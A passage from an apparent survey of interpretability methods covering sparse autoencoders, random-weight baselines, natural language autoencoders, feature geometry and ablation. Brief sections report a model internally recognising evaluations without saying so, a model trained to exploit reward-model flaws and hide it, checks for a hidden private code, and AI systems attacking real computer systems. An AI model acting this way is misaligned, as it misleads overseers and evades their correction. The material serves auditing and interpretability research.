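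A study with 71 participants compared the score with human judgement. Each of its 1,000 questions showed two sets of 16 images, each set containing the images that most strongly activated one neuron, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Each question received three answers, and the majority decided. People chose the set with the higher score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7%, barely better than chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

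The researchers then scored SAEs trained on CLIP's image encoder. In each layer they tested, CLIP's best neuron scored only 0.01. When an SAE had no more entries than the layer had neurons, its best entry scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. With 64 times as many entries, the best score was 1.00 in every case.

The scores of typical entries are more informative than a perfect score, because an entry that is active for only two nearly identical photographs would get a perfect score too, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain such an entry. In one SAE as wide as the layer, about 90% of the entries scored higher than the original neurons. Typical scores rose with the width of the dictionary until it was four times as wide as the layer, then fell.

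The score also depends on how DINOv2 measures similarity. An entry that responds to objects at the left edge of a picture would be easy to describe, but it would score poorly if DINOv2 gave a lamp and a dog very different lists of numbers. Participants saw only the 16 images that activated each entry most strongly, so the study did not test whether weaker activations fit the same concept.

### SAEs on random networks

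A good score might reflect what the model learned, or it might come from the data and the method. Heap and colleagues separated these possibilities by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at different depths. For each SAE, they sampled 100 entries and measured how well a language model did at fuzzing. They compared five variants of each Pythia model:

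| Variant | What is random | Fuzzing score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | High | Rises with depth |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | All weights except those that turn tokens into activations and back | Close to trained in larger models | Low |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | All weights, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Close to trained in larger models | Low |
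| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before Pythia's training began | Close to trained in larger models | Low |
| Control | The input: every token gets fresh random numbers each time it occurs | Near chance | High |

The fuzzing results for the trained and random variants overlapped in the largest model. In the smallest model, the random variants did noticeably worse, which agrees with an earlier finding by Anthropic that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

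The control helps explain why random networks score so well. Even when every weight is random, the word "dog" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time. The random layers transform that list consistently, so an SAE can find an entry that is active for "dog" and a language model can describe it. The control removes this consistency by giving "dog" a different list at every occurrence, and the scores drop to chance even though all the weights are trained.

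Heap and colleagues therefore looked for a measure of how far an entry goes beyond single words. They took the passages that activated an entry most strongly and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

An entry that is active only for "dog" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active for eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers encode more abstract properties. In the random models, it tended to be lower, and the entries did not become more complex with depth. But entropy was also high in the control, where the entries had no consistent meaning, so it does not measure meaning. It separates learned from unlearned features only when combined with a score for the descriptions.

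One could defend the SAE here. "Active for the word 'dog'" may be a perfectly accurate description of a direction in a random network. Heap and colleagues allow for this and suggest that a random network may preserve sparse structure that is already in its input. Suppose an input $x$ is a mixture of a few active features $z$, so that $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $D$ holds the feature directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. After multiplication by any weight matrix $W$,

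$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The same sparse features are present, but along new directions. On this view, the SAE works as intended, and it is a mistake to conclude that the model learned the features.

Heap and colleagues' experiments with small random networks gave some support to this idea, but also to the possibility that a random network adds apparent structure as well as preserving it. They compared sparse synthetic inputs with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread. SAEs needed far fewer active entries to describe the sparse inputs than the noise. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a random two-layer network, because the network's output was fairly sparse whatever the input. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

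The result may not carry over to every kind of data. Other researchers had found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that rare concepts in language tend to have their own words, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare and has no single input symbol. Video probably contains both kinds of concept. Patches of grass look alike, so a feature for grass could appear in a random network, but a feature for leftward motion requires comparing frames.

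### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model as it was and randomised the SAE instead. If a high score shows that an SAE has found the model's features, an SAE that cannot learn its encoder, which sets when each entry is active, or its decoder, which holds the entries' directions, should score much lower. They tested three restricted versions:

- The Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change, while its encoder learns normally.
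- The Soft-Frozen Decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights, so it learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.

They trained all of these, along with ordinary SAEs, on activations from the middle of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens and dictionaries of 73,728 entries. On the 100-passage interpretability test described above, the best restricted version scored 0.87 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.90.

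They also used two tests that do not involve descriptions. Sparse probing picks the one entry whose activity differs most between, say, positive and negative reviews, and measures how well a probe on that entry alone distinguishes them. Causal editing replaces some of the entries' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still complete other facts about Paris correctly, such as which language its people speak. The best restricted version scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

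These headline figures combine the best results of different versions. The full results for BatchTopK, a type of SAE that limits the average number of active entries, are less uniform:

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
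| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single restricted version matches full training on everything. Korznikov and colleagues also ran 30 comparisons for each measure, across two language models, with three random seeds each. Full training was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

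$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, nearly every feature is almost at right angles to a random $r$. Training can therefore give $d$ a similarity of about 0.6 to whichever feature it likes. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is practically zero, which is right, but an entry does not have to point exactly at a feature to be useful. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, causal editing fell only to 0.68. With directions that could not move at all, it fell to about 0.56.

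Freezing the decoder also does not prevent the SAE from learning when its entries should be active, which is all that automatic interpretation tests. The Frozen Encoder is the more relevant comparison for descriptions in words, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its entries scoring above 0.7. That is still a sizeable number of describable entries from random weights, and some had descriptions as abstract as those of ordinary SAEs. This result and the similar scores of the soft-frozen version make a high average score weak evidence that the dictionary's directions are the model's own.

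The team ran a smaller comparison on CLIP between existing SAEs and ones with random weights, looking at images that activated rare entries at several strengths. Some trained entries in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. This was a visual inspection without scores, so it gives only a rough idea of the problem in vision.

### Known features in synthetic data

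Nobody knows the correct features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries, then checked how many of the true directions it found.

In the more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times more frequent than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were the most frequent ones.

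Some of this failure is forgivable. The logarithm of each feature's frequency was spread evenly between $-5.5$ and $-1.2$ (in powers of ten), so the most frequent fraction $q$ of the features accounts for a share of roughly

$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all activity. For $q = 0.08$ this is 55%, and for $q = 0.43$ it is nearly 99%. An SAE that finds the most frequent 8% of the features has found the source of over half of what happens in the data. For safety work this is little comfort, because a rare feature may be the one that matters.

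In the simpler setting, all the features were equally frequent, so differences in frequency can't explain poor recovery. The same three types still recovered almost none of the features, though they explained at least 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of active entries for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

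TopK's success counts in favour of SAEs, but it did not carry over to Gemma, where the restricted versions of TopK were again competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. They propose that new types of SAE should have to clearly outperform the frozen versions, much as control tasks require a probe to do better on real labels than on random ones.

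### Describing a whole activation

Automatic interpretation labels one dictionary entry at a time, so it depends on the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, removed the dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer $V$ receives the activation at one token and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor $R$ receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the squared error:

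$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a better reconstruction.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on another model's summaries of the text that led up to each activation. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance after the first stage and 60 to 80% after the full training.

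The two parts could still have learned a private code that hides information in the wording. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the usable information is in the texts' ordinary meaning.

However, the texts made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same during training even as the reconstructions improved. Most false claims were related to the input. For example, the text for a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting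 a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

These checks concern the input, which anyone can read. Claims about what the model is computing are harder to verify, so the researchers tested some of them by changing the model's activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the NLA text for the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text, along with related words, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were odd.

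The researchers also looked for signs that Claude was treating a conversation as an evaluation. They counted a response as showing signs if the NLA text for any of 50 random tokens referred to a test. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Only two of 50 ordinary coding conversations met it, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model's activations towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered them away from it. It stayed level or fell when they made the prompts more realistic.

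This is good evidence that the texts track something in the activations, though the researchers don't regard the rate as a calibrated measure. A text can also omit important information, since the loss rewards the verbalizer for describing whatever accounts for the most variance, which may not be what matters most in the model's computation. V-JEPA 2 is a video encoder and can't produce text, so applying the method to it would require a separate language model as the verbalizer. That model might supply a plausible account from its own knowledge, which is the objection Liu raised.

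### Usefulness as a rival criterion

Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards judging a method by what it helps people do. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems. The team would measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. They also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only if those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude model, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

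A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of studying models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems, and the causes need to be investigated.

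Usefulness has an advantage over a description score, because a method that only appears to work should fail when somebody relies on it. However, a reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so requiring near-term results may exclude the most important work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that interpretability methods have to compete with methods that ignore the model's internals and need fewer resources, so the work that survives is the work that scores best on the metric rather than the work that improves understanding. The post gives NLAs as an example of work that fails by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the reasoning that the verbalizer is supposed to reveal can be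 made up.

An auditing experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is a partial reply. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. In the experiment, AI agents tried to find the root cause of this behaviour. Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. SAEs did not reliably help in any set-up. The SAE had entries for single symptoms, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the underlying idea of reward-model bias.

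The same experiment shows that a method can be useful for finding a model's flaws without providing knowledge of its internals. Some agents could search the pretraining data, which included invented documents describing the flaws. They often found these documents almost immediately, without examining any activations, and giving them an NLA as well did not help.

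## Directions, circles and other shapes

Most of the methods described so far assume that a network encodes each property along a single direction in activation space. A linear probe looks for one such direction, and a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of them. But a ball's direction of motion is an angle, which wraps around and so does not fit on a line. Researchers have also reported circles, fractals and sums of convex regions, which raises the question of which shapes should count as interpretable structure.

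### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers call the idea that networks encode concepts as directions the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three claims that went by this name:

- Subspace: changing one concept always moves a word's vector the same way, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".
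- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept.
- Intervention: adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They made the claims exact for the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, $x$, into a vector $\lambda(x)$. It also has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every possible next word $y$, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}$. A vector $\bar\gamma$ represents male versus female on the output side if $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, and the difference for every similar pair, is a positive multiple of $\bar\gamma$. The claim about reading then follows directly:

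$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

A linear probe with weights $\bar\gamma$ therefore recovers the model's own odds, up to a factor $\alpha$ that depends on the pair of words.

Changing the concept requires a different vector, $\bar\lambda$, which points from contexts like "He is the monarch of England" to ones like "She is the monarch of England". These contexts differ in gender but not in anything that can vary independently of it. Park and colleagues proved that adding $\bar\lambda$ to $\lambda(x)$ raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of French over English.

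A two-dimensional example shows why the vectors can differ. Suppose the reading vector is $(1, 0)$ for gender and $(1, 1)$ for language. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the activations raises both log-odds by 1, so it makes the output more female and more French. Adding $(1, -1)$ raises the gender log-odds by 1 and leaves the language log-odds unchanged. Steering a model along a probe's weights may therefore change more than the property the probe reads.

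Training does not determine the angles between these vectors either. If $A$ is any invertible matrix, replacing every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ with $(A^{\top})^{-1}\lambda$ gives the same probabilities. Park and colleagues therefore chose to measure angles with a causal inner product, which puts concepts that can vary independently at right angles. Under this inner product, the reading and writing vectors coincide. They estimated it from the covariance of the word vectors in LLaMA-2 and found that the resulting angles fit the meanings of the concepts they tested.

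Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the account to categories such as "animal", which they represent as polytopes, solid shapes with flat faces. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the right angles and polytopes in these two papers turn up practically everywhere, even where they should not. This is plausible on mathematical grounds alone, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, and any four points that do not lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

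Work on sparse autoencoders uses the name "linear representation hypothesis" for a different claim. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) use it for the assumptions behind superposition, namely that activations are sparse sums of nearly orthogonal directions. A model could encode gender and language as Park and colleagues describe without meeting these assumptions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether "hypothesis" is the right word, since much of the literature assumes linearity to justify its tools without testing it.

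### Why an angle needs two numbers

Suppose a network stored a ball's direction as a single number of degrees. Directions of 10° and 350° are almost the same, but their codes would be 340 apart, and the average of the codes would be 180°, the opposite direction. Storing the cosine and sine avoids this:

$$10^\circ \to (0.98,\ 0.17), \qquad 350^\circ \to (0.98,\ -0.17)$$

These points are only 0.35 apart, while opposite directions are 2 apart. Their average, $(0.98, 0)$, lies at 0°, as it should.

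No single number that changes smoothly with an angle can distinguish every direction. Let $f(\theta)$ be such a code. The difference $f(\theta) - f(\theta + 180^\circ)$ reverses its sign when $\theta$ increases by 180°, so it must be zero at some angle, and there two opposite directions have the same code. A smooth code for an angle therefore needs at least two coordinates. A linear probe can still read both of them, so a circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane.

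### Days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in language models. They needed a way to tell a true two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that someone has plotted together. By their definition, a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of two conditions:

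- The parts are independent, so that $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never overlap, and in one of them $b$ is always zero. An example is a code for dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis.

A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are not independent and neither stays at zero for a whole group of angles. On a unit circle, if the first coordinate is 1, the second has to be 0. Rotating the circle does not change it, so the same is true for any choice of perpendicular axes.

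Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around some line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

To find candidates, the researchers grouped SAE dictionary entries with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and scored the resulting clouds of points. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. All three formed circles, with the days, years and months in the correct order. The researchers could not tell whether the other high-ranking groups encoded something they had failed to recognise.

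The plots alone are weak evidence because the researchers chose the principal components that showed each circle most clearly, and PCA tends to produce circles whenever neighbouring items are similar. They therefore also changed the activations on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed 143 of 144 similar prompts about months.

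The researchers trained a probe to map the activations for day $\alpha$ to the point $(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$. They then moved the activations to another day's point and replaced the part of the activations outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations with those for the other day. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

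GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts and 10 of the 144 month prompts right, about what guessing would achieve. So a model can have a well-formed circle without being able to do the arithmetic that a circle would make easy.

A simpler reading is that each day or month has its own one-dimensional feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that features in superposition can form a circle of months because the features for related months tend to be active together, and proposes checking whether an arrangement matches these patterns of co-activation. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does. This fits a circle that encodes continuous time, but a blend of separate Monday and Tuesday features would also lie between the two days.

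A circle like this is easy to miss in a list of SAE features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that curved structures for days, colours and temperature were spread over groups of features, and no single feature captured the shape.

### Belief states

Researchers found the circle of weekdays without first deriving it from a theory. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead calculated a shape from the process that produced the training data, then looked for it in the activations.

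The data came from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One of their examples endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. It has three states: $s_0$, which emits 0, $s_1$, which emits 1, and $s_R$, which emits either with equal probability. Someone who knows these rules but starts reading partway through has to work out the current state from the tokens. If $\eta$ lists the probabilities of the three states, then after a token $x$ the new list is

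$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

At first each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. It came either from $s_1$, in which case the process is now in $s_R$ (weight 1/3), or from $s_R$, in which case it is now in $s_0$ (weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). After rescaling, the probabilities are 2/3 for $s_R$ and 1/3 for $s_0$. Further tokens work the same way:

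| Tokens seen | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_R$ | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next token is equally uncertain after "1, 0" and after "0, 1". But if it is 0, the token after that must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose this distinction, so an optimal predictor has to track the whole distribution over hidden states, called the belief state. This argument holds strictly for a recurrent network, which carries everything forward in its internal state. Shai and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis for transformers, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens.

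Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For Mess3, another process with three states and three tokens, the belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear regression from its 64 final activations to the three probabilities. The regression's outputs closely reproduced the fractal.

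This regression is a linear probe whose labels are belief states, so it needs the same checks as other probes. When the researchers fitted it on 20% of the data, the fractal also appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

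Calculating the shape beforehand makes the match much more convincing. Someone who searches many projections of 64 activations for a familiar shape may eventually find one, and it is hard to say how many other shapes would have seemed just as meaningful. In this case, the theory determined each input sequence's position in the triangle before anyone fitted the regression. A linear map can only stretch, turn, flatten and shift all the activations together, so it cannot move individual held-out sequences to their correct positions.

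The prediction could also have failed. One test used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. A transformer can predict this process perfectly without encoding the belief states linearly, as someone later showed by building one by hand. In the trained transformer, however, distances between the encoded beliefs closely followed distances between the true ones ($R^2 = 0.95$), and followed differences in next-token probabilities much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). This geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers, which also gave the regression more inputs.

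The experiments did not include interventions on the activations, so they do not show that the transformer uses the belief states to make its predictions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found a different fractal in the activations between the attention and feed-forward steps of transformers trained on Mess3, and attributed it to constraints on how attention can update beliefs.

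The processes had only three to five states, and nobody can write down the hidden process behind English or internet video. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that a transformer might track beliefs when a hidden Markov model generates its whole language, but not in natural text. It therefore puts a known hidden variable in more realistic text and tests for belief states there.

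### Convex regions in DINOv2

For natural images, Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) started from the sparse-dictionary hypothesis and looked for where it failed. They trained an archetypal SAE, the more stable variant described earlier, on DINOv2's activations. Its dictionary had 32,000 entries, with eight active per patch, and explained more than 88% of the variance.

They then examined which entries matter for three tasks. If $a \approx zD$, where $z$ holds the strengths and $D$ is the dictionary, a linear probe with weights $W$ computes $aW^{\top} \approx z(DW^{\top})$. Each entry thus has its own weight in the task, and its importance is that weight multiplied by its average strength.

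Object classification used a wide range of entries. For many classes, the most important ones included an "Elsewhere" entry, which was active on patches around the object but not on the object itself. This entry became inactive when the researchers removed the object, so it was not simply a background detector. A heat map of such an entry would wrongly suggest that the classifier relied on the background. For labelling image regions, the top 50 entries all followed object outlines. For estimating depth, the main entries responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture. These results describe what probes for each task use from DINOv2, which may differ from what DINOv2 uses in its own training task.

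Dictionary entries important for the same task were more alike than random ones, and some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions. The dictionary therefore did not look like a set of nearly orthogonal directions. Three entries encoded a patch's position and were active throughout the data set. Some of the similarity between entries may come from the SAE, since the archetypal constraint keeps every direction among the real activations.

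Fel and colleagues propose a different shape, which they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It describes each activation as a sum of points from a few convex regions:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j} z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1$$

The vectors $a_{ij}$ are the corners of region $i$, and $S$ is the small set of regions in use. The activation for an image patch of a brown rabbit might combine a point near the "rabbit" corner of an animal region with one near the "brown" corner of a colour region. Under this hypothesis, pushing an activation towards "rabbit" should strengthen the concept only up to the corner, whereas a direction has no natural end.

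Attention works in a similar way, which makes the idea attractive. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to one, and the layer adds up the heads. But this is true of every transformer, including one with random weights, so it isn't evidence that training produced meaningful regions. The hypothesis also requires a fixed set of corners, but the vectors a head averages change from image to image.

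The researchers call their experimental results compatible evidence rather than proof. With about ten corner points per image, they reconstructed the patches as accurately as the SAE did. This is impressive for so few points, though fitting points to each image is easier than building one dictionary for all images. They also found that straight lines between two patches' activations quickly left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it. Those paths would stay close whatever the shape, because they are made of real activations.

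Even if the hypothesis is right, a layer's activations do not determine the regions. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles, one pointing up and one pointing down, but also the sum of three line segments. Someone who saw only the hexagon could not tell which shapes produced it. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to help choose between the possible sets of regions.

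### Roles and fillers

A sum of concepts has no order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same encoding. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this with tensor product representations, a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in the 1980s. It pairs each filler, such as a word, with a role, such as subject. The product $f \otimes r$ is a table of every number in the filler's vector multiplied by every number in the role's. If cats is $(1, 0)$, dogs is $(0, 1)$, subject is $(1, 0)$ and object is $(0, 1)$, then, leaving out the verb,

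$$\text{cats chase dogs} \to \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{dogs chase cats} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their method, DISCOVER, works in three steps:

1. The researcher specifies the fillers and roles in each input.
2. Training finds vectors $f_i$ and $r_i$, a matrix $W$ and a constant $b$ that make $W\big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\big) + b$ as close as possible to the network's activations.
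3. The researcher puts these approximations in place of the real activations and checks whether the network still gives the right answer.

OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b passed this test on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. With roles designed for each task, replacing the activations for the input across all layers lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on average. The researchers could also edit single parts. When they moved "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model answered as if the economists were polite. An average of 90.3% of edits succeeded across 31 kinds of edit.

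Several controls suggest that DISCOVER cannot fit just anything, despite its many adjustable numbers. Giving every filler the same role, which discards order, failed for small networks that copied or reversed lists but worked for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. In the small networks, a scheme with 729 roles also did worse than one with 21.

McCoy and colleagues then left certain pairs out of DISCOVER's training, such as the letter C in third place. If the network stored "C in third place" as a single unrelated direction, DISCOVER could not approximate it from other pairs. The approximations for the missing pairs were clearly better than chance for almost every network, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

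A successful fit does not show which roles the network uses, because a scheme that counts positions from both ends can reproduce one that counts only from the left. The other major schemes for encoding symbols in vectors are special cases of the formula.

### When a shape is too easy to find

Each new shape gives researchers another way to succeed, and *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes the field's broad geometric hypotheses as resting on "suggestive yet partial evidence". A shape is informative to the extent that it rules things out. If a network encodes lists by position from the left, for example, then its encodings $E$ must satisfy

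$$E(\text{QMZ}) - E(\text{QS}) + E(\text{VS}) = E(\text{VMZ})$$

Most possible encodings would violate this. By contrast, a finding that some activations form a polytope rules out very little.

A circle is stronger evidence of structure if its points must also be in the right order. Seven days can go around a circle in 360 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and a ball's eight directions in 2,520. The correct order is therefore unlikely to arise by chance, but it may simply reflect similarities in the input. Balls rolling in similar directions produce similar pixels, so even a random network might place neighbouring directions side by side. The ring of direction neurons in V-JEPA 2 needs to be compared with the arrangement in such a network.

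The right null baseline depends on the shape being tested. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) tests whether a coding direction stays the same across conditions. Its baseline shuffles the order of the activation dimensions separately for each condition, which keeps each condition's values but breaks any direction the conditions share. This baseline would be too easy to beat in a test for a circle, because the shuffling would also destroy the similarity between neighbouring points.

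The map from activations to the shape also needs limits. A researcher who can use any map can turn the activations for the 392 ball clips into a perfect circle, or any other figure, as long as no two activations are identical. Shai and colleagues required a linear map, which removes most of this freedom. Tests of what a model uses have the same problem, because an unrestricted map can make almost any network appear to carry out almost any algorithm.

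## Structure the model uses

A model uses an encoded property if changing only the encoding changes the model's output in the way that a real change in the property would. This criterion of causal use concerns what the rest of the network does with the information in a layer, whereas a probe's score and the geometry of the layer's activations describe what the layer contains.

Probes cannot test whether a model uses the structure they find. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network built so that a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

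### Removing, adding and swapping

Ablation removes part of an activation and lets the rest of the network run. To remove a direction $v$ of length one, a researcher subtracts the activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

If $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $v \cdot h = 2$, and removing the component along $v$ leaves $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. Zero may be an unusual value for that component, so researchers often set it to its average over many inputs instead.

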